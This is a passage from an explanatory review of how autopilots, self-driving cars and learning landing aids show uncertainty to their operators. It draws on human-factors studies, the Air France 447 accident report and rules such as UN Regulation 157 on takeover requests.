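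Tests of gauges against other forms have mostly found small differences. Kunze and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Noah and colleagues in which people matched verbal, numerical and pictorial displays to the intended reliability of a lane-keeping system about equally well. Placement may matter more than form. Kunze and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, in which people relied more appropriately on an automated target-identification aid when the same graphic showed both the identification and its reliability.

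A blurred or faded icon shows both an object and the doubt about it. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, asked people to decide whether radar contacts were hostile or friendly. Some saw icons that were more degraded the less certain the identification was. Others saw a probability along with either degraded or sharp icons. People with only the degraded icons did better than the other groups on some measures and as well on the rest. Adding a probability to a degraded icon brought no benefit, perhaps because it was one more thing to read.

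Designers can show uncertainty about a radar contact by blurring its symbol on the screen. An autopilot's uncertainty about its own landing has no such symbol, although designers could blur the projected touchdown point. A pilot may also mistake a blurred symbol for a faulty screen.

### Drawn distributions

A drawn distribution shows the range of possible outcomes and how likely each is. The best-known kind is the error bar. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, explain that people misread error bars because the same bar may stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval. The bar is also separate from the main value, so people may treat it as an extra and ignore it. A density curve avoids this separation by showing the most likely value and the spread in one shape, but estimating a probability from it means judging an area by eye.

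Kay and colleagues designed the quantile dot plot so that people could estimate a probability by counting dots. Suppose the autopilot predicts a sideways drift on landing of 4 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and that up to 8 metres is safe. The software calculates 20 drift values, evenly spaced in probability so that each represents a 5% chance, and stacks them as dots along a scale in metres. Two dots, at about 8.3 and 9.9 metres, fall beyond the limit. The pilot counts 2 in 20, or a 10% chance of unsafe drift, which is close to the exact bell-curve figure of 9.1%.

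In an online survey, 541 people, 90% of them users of an app that predicts arrival times, estimated probabilities such as the chance that a bus would come within 10 minutes. Each person used a density curve, a row of 50 stripes, a plot of 20 dots and a plot of 100 dots. When the true chance was 50%, estimates from the 20 dots had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. They were about 1.15 times as precise as estimates from the density curve, a gain of only 1 to 3 points. Estimates from the 100 dots were no more precise than those from the curve, perhaps because people stopped counting and judged the area.

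People also felt most confident in their answers with the 20-dot plot, at 81 on a 100-point scale, compared with 73 for the next best display. It was the only display where more confident people tended to make smaller errors, and the link was weak.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested how people act on probabilities, rather than estimate them, when deciding about catching a bus. With dot plots, the quality of people's decisions had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 points lower than in the control condition. Cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus will have come by each minute, did nearly as well. This is surprising because Kay and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found such curves unfamiliar and needed training. Both displays led to better decisions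 than text, and the results with text depended on which probability it stated.

A 20-dot plot doesn't show risks below 2.5%, which matter more to pilots than to bus passengers. In the landing example, the outermost dot marks the distance that only 2.5% of landings exceed. If the safe limit were 12 metres, about 0.4% of landings, or 1 in 260, would exceed it. No airline would accept that rate, yet every dot would lie inside the limit. Counting dots also takes a few seconds, which a pilot on final approach may not have.

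### Colour and motion

Augmented reality draws the signal onto the operator's view of the road or runway. Kunze and colleagues note that ordinary figures and dials projected onto a windscreen can distract drivers from the road. They also note that drivers perform worse with these projections than with a dashboard display, even though they rate the projections more highly. Overlays attached to objects in the scene might avoid this problem.

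The researchers tested 11 ways of varying such an overlay, including its colour, brightness, size, sharpness and how fast it moved or flashed. They put each variation into a picture of a driving scene at three levels and asked 46 people to sort the levels. Half saw overlays for steering, and half saw overlays for braking and accelerating. An agreement score of 1 meant that everybody sorted the levels in the same order, and 0.5 meant that people shared no order.

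| Feature that varied | Score, steering | Score, braking and accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Hue (blue, purple, red) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Transparency | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Flashing rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sharpness | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Position | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Coarseness of texture | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Participants also liked hue best. They gave it 83 out of 100 for steering and 79 for braking and accelerating. No other feature scored above 68.

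Participants in the sorting task sorted the pictures by urgency rather than uncertainty, because people in pilot studies had struggled with the ideas of system uncertainty and reliability, and urgency was a more familiar word. This probably explains why they tended to rank sharp, vivid overlays in the driving scene as more urgent, although people take blurred or pale symbols on maps to mean uncertain data. A designer who fades the lane markings to show uncertainty in the car's steering might therefore make the problem look less pressing.

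Participants also saw the three levels side by side on a computer screen, whereas a driver sees one level at a time, in changing light, and must remember what the others look like. Kunze and colleagues warn that colours may mean different things in other cultures. They also warn that a signal is harder to pick out at a glance when several visual features vary at once, unless they all convey the same message. Using colour for doubt about steering and flashing for doubt about braking could therefore be harder to read than either alone.

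A vehicle can also signal uncertainty through its movement. In two conditions of *Uncertainty on Display*, the car did this by braking, speeding up again and then stopping. Seven of the 26 participants read this as uncertainty or hesitation, but three thought the system had made an error, three thought the car had changed its mind, and two were confused. Participants rated this signal as harder to notice and less intuitive than the percentage. Irregular movement can also come from a real malfunction, so an operator cannot be sure that it is a deliberate signal.

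### Light at the edge of vision, sound and vibration

An operator looking elsewhere will miss any of these visual forms that don't catch the eye. Kunze and colleagues had earlier proposed combining seat vibration with lights in the driver's peripheral vision, which can alert drivers to a change in uncertainty when they aren't looking at the dashboard.

The feature that worked best in the sorting task may not work at the edge of vision. Kunze and colleagues explain that people see detailed colour and shape in only a small part of the visual field at any moment. An operator could miss a strip of light at the edge of vision changing from blue to red, but should be more likely to notice a change in its brightness or flashing rate. A strip that used brightness or flashing would have only a few distinguishable levels, and the operator would need to know what it referred to.

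Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, and speech can convey the reason for a machine's doubt as well as the degree. The main drawback of sound is that it interrupts. A chime or spoken sentence also ends, so a pilot who was talking to the tower cannot check it again like a gauge. Continuous sound remains available, but people may tune it out or come to resent it.

Vibration is private and doesn't compete with conversation, which makes it useful in a noisy cab. It can vary in strength, rhythm and place, for example on the left of the seat for doubt about the left lane. But a rough road or turbulence can mask it, and these tend to be worst when there is most doubt to signal. Vibration also reaches only people in contact with the machine. On the China Airlines 747, a pilot could have felt the control wheel turning only with hands on it.

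### Why better-placed trust need not improve decisions

An easy-to-read display does not always improve results. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in an AI (cited in *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), but did not improve the decisions that people and the AI made together.

Suppose a machine makes 100 decisions, showing 95% confidence on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. If its confidence is perfectly calibrated, it gets 57 of the first group and 24 of the second right, or 81 in total. If a person accepts every decision shown at 95% and takes over every one shown at 60%, the total will exceed 81 only if the person gets more than 24 of the 40 doubtful cases right.

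| Person's success on the 40 doubtful cases | Right decisions in total | Change from the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77 | −4 |
| 60% | 81 | 0 |
| 80% | 89 | +8 |

In every row, the person trusts the machine more where it is more reliable, but only the person in the last row improves on the machine's results. The gain is the number of cases the person takes over times the difference between their success rate and the machine's on those cases. Cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too, so a person deciding whether to take over should compare the machine's chance of success with their own. A display that shows only the machine's chance gives half of that comparison. Ventura and colleagues cite recent work that argues for considering both.

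Experimental design can also hide the gain. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers point out in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* that most studies of displayed confidence use an AI that outperforms people, which leaves people fewer chances to contribute.

Verame and colleagues found a similar gap between reliance and results. They gave 60 people, almost all from one university, 30 minutes to complete up to 30 small tasks. Participants could correct the grammar of an English paragraph or work on a transcription of a handwritten page, which they could check, accept unread or leave. The transcriptions appeared to come from software, but the researchers had typed them and planted errors so that confidence labels, from "very low" to "very high", roughly matched the number of mistakes. Half of the participants saw the labels.

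Those participants completed about 350 transcriptions, compared with about 260 for the others, and accepted a larger share unread. Their unread acceptances mostly went to the right place, with 55% at "very high" confidence and 30% at "high". Yet the share of tasks they got right did not differ significantly from the other group's, and neither did their speed or their pay. (The researchers didn't measure trust, so this is evidence about reliance only.)

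One likely reason is that checking didn't work well. The pages were in Filipino, which no participant knew, so checking meant comparing letters one by one. Across both groups, 91 of the 495 transcriptions that people checked still contained errors afterwards. A confidence display can direct people to doubtful cases without making them better at fixing the errors. Similarly, the pilot needs to be good at landing by hand in a strong crosswind, which depends on practice that automation tends to reduce.

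### Current confidence or a general statement

A manual might state that an autopilot lands safely in 98% of approaches or is weak in strong crosswinds, while a live display would show the autopilot's confidence in the current landing. Behzad and colleagues compared these general and case-by-case forms of information in a study of 272 people recruited online. Participants read short descriptions of Californians and decided whether each person earned more than $80,000. Four of the five groups had help from a program that was right in 80% of cases. All participants learned after each decision whether it was correct.

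| Help given | Average share of 40 decisions that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Program's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the program is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the program's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy, and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people with no help, while the general statement of accuracy made little difference. The confidence group also beat the program's 80% accuracy by about one decision in 40, so here people and machine together did better than either alone. On this task, people alone were nearly as good as the program.

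The information about similar people was a test of whether a machine could report its strengths and weaknesses. The researchers trained a second model on the first one's mistakes, used it to sort people into groups, and showed how often the first model was right for each group. They conclude that this helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than plain confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the second model identified the first one's mistakes with only 66% accuracy. It is safer to conclude that either form of information about the current case helped.

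General warnings had a small effect in the skin-cancer study by Ventura and colleagues. Participants received one of five briefings before judging 15 cases. Some briefings showed the classifier doing well or badly. One also warned that turning, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the score even though the skin was the same. Only that warning had a detectable effect, and only on ratings of individual cases, not on trust in the system as a whole.

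Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered far more than the briefing. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings lay from actual performance, and the briefing explained about 3%. Part of that difference probably arises because actual performance itself varied between sets. For the raw trust ratings, the figures were much closer, at about 6% and 5%.

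Unlike a live number, a briefing can cover weaknesses that the autopilot cannot detect in itself, such as having no landings above 20 knots in its training records. But the pilot has to remember the briefing months later and recognise the situation it describes.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

The live confidence value helps only if it is roughly right. Behzad and colleagues included 8 wrong predictions among those for 40 people, 4 with low confidence and 4 with misleadingly high confidence. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the confidence were less likely to follow a wrong prediction when its confidence was low, and more likely to follow it when it was high. Showing the program's accuracy for similar people had the same two effects.

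People also respond to displayed doubt when it is unwarranted. Verame and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai and colleagues with a mobile robot that could drive itself or share control with its operator. Operators switched to shared control whenever the robot's displayed confidence fell, even though its reliability had not changed.

The harm from a wrong displayed probability depends on which decision it changes. For example, a pilot who lands safely by hand 90% of the time in strong crosswinds has reason to leave the autopilot on only when its displayed chance of landing safely is above 90%.

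| Displayed chance | True chance | Pilot's decision | Extra failures per 100 landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | leave it on | 0 |
| 95% | 75% | leave it on | 15 |
| 85% | 95% | take over | 5 |

In the first row, an error of 7 points does not change the pilot's choice because the displayed and true figures are both above 90%. In the other rows, the two figures lie on opposite sides of the pilot's own success rate, so the pilot makes the wrong choice. Designers who report only an average calibration error can miss this, because the errors that matter are those near the point where operators switch.

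An operator can learn to correct a consistent error, like the pilot who learns to read 99% as 80%. Errors in unfamiliar situations are harder to learn to correct, because each may happen only once. A precise figure, such as the runway classifier's 99.995% for snow, also makes a wrong answer look more trustworthy than it is.

When the novelty score is high, a display can withhold the percentage and show the reason instead. Or it can show both, as the skin-cancer display did by putting the melanoma score beside a score for resemblance to the training data. Everyone in that study saw both scores, so it doesn't show whether people discount a confident prediction when the resemblance score is low.

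### How much to show

An operator might want to know the machine's estimate, the reasons for it and what will happen next. Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a way to organise this in 2014, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. It has three levels:

1. What the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve. The autopilot is flying an automatic approach to a particular runway.
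2. Why it is doing so, including its reasoning and limits. It has corrected for a crosswind of 23 knots, and the approved maximum is 25.
3. What it expects to happen, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty. It projects a drift of 4 metres, but its records contain no such wind.

The levels follow a well-known account of situation awareness, in which people first notice the elements of a situation, then understand them, then anticipate what comes next. An uncertainty display belongs mostly to the third level, so under this account it will be hard to use without the other two.

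Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants managed teams of unmanned vehicles with a software agent that recommended a main plan and an alternative for each mission. The main recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as a commander's intentions. In separate blocks of missions, participants saw the first level of information alone, the first two levels, or all three. Performance and trust rose with each added level, while workload and response time did not. The third level combined projections with uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The researchers note that earlier studies had found heavier workloads and slower responses with greater transparency.

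Behzad and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which too much information about a model led people to follow its advice more often, whether or not the advice was right. A plan that comes with reasons, projections and percentages may look well founded simply because there is so much to read.

The opposite choice is to leave out the uncertainty and show only the recommended action. Kay and colleagues describe a study by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads against ice on a limited budget. People who saw a forecast with its probability made better decisions than people who were simply told the best choice. Advice that is best on average sometimes leads to salting a road that doesn't freeze, and Kay and colleagues suggest that a few such cases can make people distrust the advice. If people can see that the chance of ice was 30%, a dry road the next morning doesn't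 show that the advice was wrong. An autopilot that recommended breaking off a landing without showing its uncertainty would face the same problem.

Designers can show a single estimate and its uncertainty in the same place. When Kay and colleagues developed their bus display, users wanted a single arrival time they could read at a glance, but a prominent time at the edge of the screen led them to ignore the probabilities. The designers moved the time onto the plot of the probability distribution so that anyone who looked at one also saw the other.

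## Uncertainty information for pilots

The autopilot in the crosswind examples is invented, but a real one, the Airbus A330's, has an unusually detailed public record. Air France flight 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its *Final Report* on the accident in 2012. The report describes what the aircraft's displays can show and reconstructs much of what the crew saw.

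### What an autopilot shows its crew

An A330 pilot relies mainly on the flight mode annunciator, a row of short labels on the main flight display, to see what the autopilot is doing. The labels name the active modes, such as holding a cruise altitude or climbing at a set rate. On the same display, the flight director draws two bars over the picture of the horizon. The vertical bar shows which way to bank, and the horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is following the path the computers have calculated.

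If the autopilot switches itself off, a red message appears, a master warning light comes on and a loud "cavalry charge" sound plays. If the automatic throttle switches itself off, the engines stay at their last thrust, an amber label flashes and a chime repeats every five seconds until the pilot takes over.

The crew gets little warning before the autopilot disconnects because of how the computers check their inputs. The A330 has three independent systems for measuring airspeed. Suppose they read 275, 274 and 272 knots. The flight-control computers use the middle value, 274. If the third reading falls to 100, they reject it and use the average of the other two. If a second reading then falls to 180, the remaining two differ too much and the computers reject both. The autopilot makes a similar comparison and disconnects when fewer than two of the three systems are valid. Until then it works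 fully, with no intermediate state in which it keeps flying but signals that its inputs are getting worse.

The A330's display shows how close the aircraft is to some limits. In cruise, a red strip on the speed scale begins about 10 knots above the current speed, and a mark for the lowest normal speed lies about 30 knots below it. But these are the limits of the aircraft, and the computers need valid speed readings to calculate some of them. When the computers reject all three speed-measuring systems, a small flag marked "SPD LIM" appears beside the scale. The A330 also doesn't directly display the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

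The manuals rely on pilots to make up for information the displays omit. They describe automation as an aid and instruct pilots to disconnect any automatic system if it behaves unexpectedly and they can't immediately explain why.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet at night on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. About eight minutes later, at 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure air pressure to determine speed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

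A blocked probe distorts several readings at once, because the computers calculate them all from the same pressure measurement. The BEA gives an example for an A330 at the same altitude.

| Quantity | Real value | Value with a blocked probe |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

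The left-hand speed reading was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. But within a second or two of the disconnection, the copilot who was flying had begun to raise the nose. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed rapidly. At 2:10:51 a stall warning began, and it sounded for 54 seconds. The copilot set full thrust and kept raising the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. The aircraft reached 38,000 feet and then fell, with its engines working normally, until it hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

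The computers had detected the fault almost instantly, and one of their checks exists to detect the blocking of several probes. But the crew saw only the consequences of the fault.

| What the computers did | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|
| Rejected the speed readings as inconsistent | Autopilot and automatic throttle off, with alarms, but no message naming the speed readings as the cause |
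| Switched to control rules that no longer prevent a stall | A message that protections were lost |
| Changed the flight director's target from cruise altitude to a climb | A new label on the mode annunciator |
| Treated the angle of attack as invalid below 60 knots | The stall warning fell silent |

The system behavior in the last row had a perverse effect. The stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall because the measured speed was too low for the angle-of-attack readings to count as valid. When the copilot lowered the nose, the speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he seems to have reacted by raising the nose, which stopped the warning. A pilot judging by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct action, was a mistake.

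The flight director bars also vanished and returned several times. For one ten-second period they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and later one of 1,400. The BEA thinks their return made them more believable, because a pilot would assume bars on the screen are valid. It also thinks the copilot may have followed them.

### Why the crew did not find the cause

The BEA lists what has to be true for a crew to respond to a fault as designers expect:

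- The signs are noticeable enough to interrupt whatever the crew is doing.
- The signs are credible and relevant.
- The crew can quickly tell which fault it is.
- The crew has practised the first actions until they are automatic.
- Nothing else in the cockpit suggests a different action.

Flight 447 met few of these conditions. The disconnection alarm was far more noticeable than the falling speed, so the pilots first noticed a problem with the autopilot. The messages that followed changed quickly, and none named the cause. One gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, so the pilots could have thought that flying too fast was the main danger. An alert about leaving the chosen altitude also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

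Pilots had reason to doubt the stall warning before flight 447. Once the normal protections are off, moderate turbulence in cruise can trigger it briefly even when the aircraft is in no danger. Air France crews had reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009, seven of them with a stall warning. In the earlier incidents that the BEA studied, nearly all crews who heard the warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Such experiences teach operators to discount alarms that are usually false. On flight 447, the warning had already sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected.

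The copilots had practised an unreliable-speed procedure in a simulator, but only in a climb shortly after take-off and without warning messages. At 35,000 feet, with a screen full of messages, they didn't connect the fault with the exercise. In the procedure, the pilot only has to set a known nose angle and thrust, which keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. According to the BEA, the safety model assumes that a crew can control the flight path and then find "the correct entry in the dictionary of procedures".

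The probes were also outside the conditions for which regulators had tested them. The BEA found that most cases of unreliable speed in cruise had occurred outside the icing conditions defined in the certification rules, and that scientists knew little about the size of ice crystals at high altitude. The probes on this aircraft met stricter requirements than the rules demanded but still iced up. This shows the weakness of a written list of limits, since the limits themselves were wrong.

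### Would a better message have saved the flight?

The BEA's explanation of the accident includes the lack of a clear display of the speed inconsistencies that the computers had identified, the missing visual confirmation of the stall, and the misleading flight director bars. It also gives great weight to training, surprise and the breakdown of cooperation between the copilots. The BEA recommends that European and American regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display.

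*The Final Chapter*, a *Flying* magazine article on the report, describes almost all the causes as related to crew training and expectations, which understates what the BEA wrote about the displays. However, the BEA doesn't claim that a message such as "speed readings disagree" would have saved the aircraft, so using the accident to argue for uncertainty displays requires an inference.

Some evidence supports that inference. The BEA found that reading the messages took time and attention that the crew needed for flying. Naming the cause in a message might have ended the crew's search for it. Investigators of an earlier Boeing 757 crash, which also involved a blocked Pitot probe, had recommended a specific warning for unreliable airspeed.

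A message giving only the cause might have changed little, because the crew did find the cause, or most of it. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds", and the other copilot also noticed the problem. Neither called for the procedure. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents of this kind in cruise had not performed the emergency manoeuvre either. A message that also gave the first action, such as the nose angle and thrust to set, would have had a better chance of helping, because the crew would not have had to remember the right procedure. Even then, the pilots would have had to read it in the first seconds, when the copilot flying was already raising the nose.

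### Showing an icing aid's changing confidence

The A330's computers classed their inputs as valid or invalid. An alternative is to show the crew a level of confidence that changes during the flight. McGuirl and Sarter studied this idea in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), using a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle icing in flight.

Icing is a good test of whether pilots know when to follow advice, because the wrong advice can be dangerous. If ice on the wing makes it stall, the pilot should lower the nose. If ice on the tail makes it stall, the pilot of many aircraft should pull the nose up. The symptoms can look similar from the cockpit.

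Operators usually know only how reliable a system is overall, so McGuirl and Sarter examined whether continually updated information about the system's confidence helps pilots calibrate their trust in the system and use it better.

Slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, describe a "confidence trend display" that showed an automated aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. The display improved trust calibration compared with information about overall reliability alone.

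An aid's earlier confidence can matter as much as its current confidence. Suppose the aid reports ice on the wing with 70% confidence. If its confidence was 50% a minute ago, the evidence for wing ice is growing, and the pilot has more reason to follow the advice. If it was 95% a minute ago, something has begun to contradict the diagnosis, and the pilot should prepare to reverse the first response. A display that shows only the current number leaves out this difference. The A330's displays similarly gave no sign of trouble until the autopilot disconnected.

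The display worked better than a statement of overall reliability, but it combined the current confidence level with its history, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped. The aid's designers had also built it to recognise icing. In a condition they had not foreseen, a steady line at 95% could make wrong advice more persuasive.

A trend line also competes for the pilot's attention with everything else in the cockpit. The NDIA slides describe a different approach by Okamura and Yamada from 2020, which shows a cue only when a person's trust clearly needs correcting. Every cue they tested improved trust calibration compared with no cue. This approach keeps the display free of cues for most of a flight, but the machine must estimate whether the pilot trusts it too much or too little, and that estimate can also be wrong.

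### Stating what comes next

Peter Johnson and Rachid Hourizi at the University of Bath designed a prototype flight computer to improve what the autopilot communicates about its plans. They wanted to test their theory that misunderstandings between pilots and autopilots come more from the autopilot's limited way of communicating than from pilots' errors. Their funder, a British research council, announced the work in *New system will improve interaction between autopilots and pilots* (2006).

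According to the announcement, a conventional autopilot shows the immediate action, such as flying at 10,000 feet, and the pilot has to work out the next action and its purpose. The prototype shows all three, modelled on how firefighters and soldiers brief one another. On an automatic landing, it might show that the aircraft is descending towards the runway, that it will next raise its nose to slow the descent, and that the aim is to touch down on the centreline.

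A display like this might have helped with one of the problems on flight 447. When the flight director bars returned with a climb as their target, the change appeared only as a label on the annunciator. A line that read "next: continue climbing at 1,400 feet a minute" would have been easier to recognise as wrong. But the prototype's messages describe the autopilot's intentions and never express doubt. An autopilot about to land in a 23-knot crosswind for the first time would show the same plan as on a calm day.

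The announcement reports that the researchers evaluated the prototype but gives no results, so there is little evidence that the prototype reduces errors. It also mentions presentations to Airbus and BAE Systems and predicts that autopilots could include the research within a decade.

### Monitoring flight functions that learn

Engineers wrote the rules that the A330's computers follow, but a landing aid built on a neural network learns its behaviour from examples. According to Valentin and colleagues, this disrupts the usual way of showing that aviation software is safe, because developers can't trace each part of a network back to a written requirement. Developers often test the network on data that it didn't see in training, which Valentin and colleagues consider insufficient. Monitoring during the flight therefore has to supply part of the evidence for safety.

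EASA's guidance for machine learning covers software that assists a person (Level 1) and software that works with a person as a team (Level 2). In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the consultation was to last three months, with a second proposal planned for 2026.

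Pilots know an aircraft's operating domain from their manuals, but a neural network inside the aircraft has its own domain, which describes the inputs it can handle. If an aircraft is allowed to land automatically at any hour but its camera system was trained only on daylight images, a pilot landing at dusk would be within the manual's limits but outside the network's. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to design the network from the operating assumptions for the whole system.

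When an input falls outside the network's range, the alert needs to state the operating limit that applies. "Camera guidance not approved in this light" is more useful to a pilot than "Image brightness below range". Some conditions may have no automatic check. The runway monitor that Dario and colleagues tested had no weather data, for example, so a pilot using such a system would have to notice fog.

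Pilots also have little time to respond to an alert. The runway detector in that test works from 3 nautical miles to 0.08 nautical miles from the runway. At an approach speed of 140 knots, the aircraft is about 77 seconds from the runway at the start of that range and about 2 seconds away at the end. An alert at the start leaves time for the crew to discuss it. Near the end, the pilot can only break off the landing, so the alert should tell the pilot to do so.

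### What happens when a monitor rejects an answer

Tests of neural-network landing aids from 2025 and 2026 have concentrated on producing an estimate and deciding whether to accept it:

- *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* adds calibrated uncertainty to its network's output, alongside the consistency check that rejects faulty estimates of the aircraft's position.
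- *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the detection of the runway itself, because an error there carries through to every later step.
- Dario and colleagues discuss monitors that compare successive images and catch a runway that appears in one and vanishes in the next.

Conformal prediction could give pilots a band on the display around the network's outline of the runway. The method uses past images to set the band's width so that the real runway lies inside it at least 95% of the time. As with robots that ask for help, this guarantee does not hold in unfamiliar conditions, where the band could be narrow and falsely reassure the crew.

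If the monitor rejects an estimate and the guidance simply disappears, the crew can see that it is gone but not why. If the guidance returns a second later, the crew may trust it more than before, as the BEA thinks happened with the flight director bars on flight 447. Dario and colleagues' combined monitor has a 39% false-alarm rate, which would make guidance flicker throughout an approach if the monitor were applied image by image. The accident suggests that guidance should instead stay off until a pilot switches it back on, as the A330's autopilot does. Under that rule, however, a single false rejection could end an automatic landing that would have gone well.

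In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that how an AI system produces its outputs must be transparent and open to scrutiny, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable. Monitors based on written limits can meet this demand more easily than distance scores can.

### Whether a certified autopilot signals a new situation

The certified A330 autopilot described by the BEA does not signal when a situation is new to it. It has no training data to compare a flight with and no novelty score. Its closest equivalent is to disconnect when its inputs are invalid, and the disconnection alarm doesn't distinguish a blocked probe from other faults. The landing aids that could calculate an image's unfamiliarity are research systems. The team behind the position-estimating network describes its work as a step toward being able to certify such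 systems. EASA's detailed specifications were still a proposal in November 2025.

Adding a novelty score to a conventional autopilot would not be enough. On flight 447, a detector that compared combinations of readings might have flagged a 249-knot tailwind as highly unusual, but the crew would still have needed to know that the speed readings were false and the aircraft was flying normally.

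## Uncertainty displays and takeover requests for drivers

The crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes between the first alarm and the impact. A driver in a level 3 car may have about ten seconds, and may be watching a film when the takeover request comes. But the request is simpler to act on because it always calls for the same response, whereas the A330 pilots had to work out what was wrong after the disconnection alarm. An uncertainty display can help before the request by showing the driver that the car is nearing its limits.

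### From the request to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 110 km/h while its driver reads. A takeover then has these steps:

1. *The car foresees a limit.* A map shows the exit where the motorway ends. Roadworks or a bank of fog may appear with much less notice.
2. *The car signals*, usually with a sound and a message on the dashboard.
3. *The driver looks up* and works out which lane the car is in, how fast it is going and what is around it.
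4. *The driver's hands and feet reach the controls*, and the driver steers, brakes or accelerates for the first time.
5. *The driver gains stable control*, without swerving or braking too hard.
6. *If the driver does nothing*, the car brings itself to a stop.

A malfunction can remove the first step, because a car cannot foresee that a sensor is about to break.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a review of research on drivers and automated cars, notes that looking at the road, understanding the scene and being able to control the car develop at different rates. The time to the first touch of the wheel is therefore an incomplete measure of readiness. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies "I'm ready", which may reflect understanding of the road, confidence in the car or politeness.

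*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis that used simulators and on-road trials, reports that people react more slowly after a period of automated driving and that suddenly taking back control sharply raises their workload.

### Time allowances in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. A 2022 amendment raised their maximum permitted speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed them to change lanes.

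| Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Known limit ahead, such as an exit | Send the request early enough to stop before the limit if the driver doesn't respond |
| Unexpected limit | Send the request on detecting it |
| Request under way | Strengthen the warning within 4 seconds, with a signal the driver can feel |
| No response from the driver | Begin to stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request started |
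| Severe fault in the car | May begin to stop at once |
| Driver seems unavailable, for example asleep | Warn at once, and send a takeover request if the warning has gone on for 15 seconds |

After a takeover request, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. If it holds its speed for those ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal maximum for this manoeuvre, it needs about 200 metres from request to standstill at 60 km/h and about 520 metres at 130 km/h. A map can give that much notice of an exit, but a car's sensors may give less notice of fog or roadworks, so estimating trouble early is more valuable at higher speeds.

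Up to 2025, carmakers offered level 3 driving only in narrow conditions. Honda leased 100 level 3 cars in Japan in 2021, Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. The first versions worked only in slow motorway traffic, up to 60 km/h. Few drivers have therefore had a level 3 takeover request on a real road, and most experiments on uncertainty displays use simulators.

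### A gauge, a face and a heartbeat

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues had 59 people in a simulator supervise a car that drove itself through snow. Some saw a seven-bar gauge on the dashboard that showed the car's ability to keep driving. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with the gauge spent longer on other tasks and looked at the road less, yet took over faster than drivers without it. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) report in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* that drivers with the gauge also trusted the car less.

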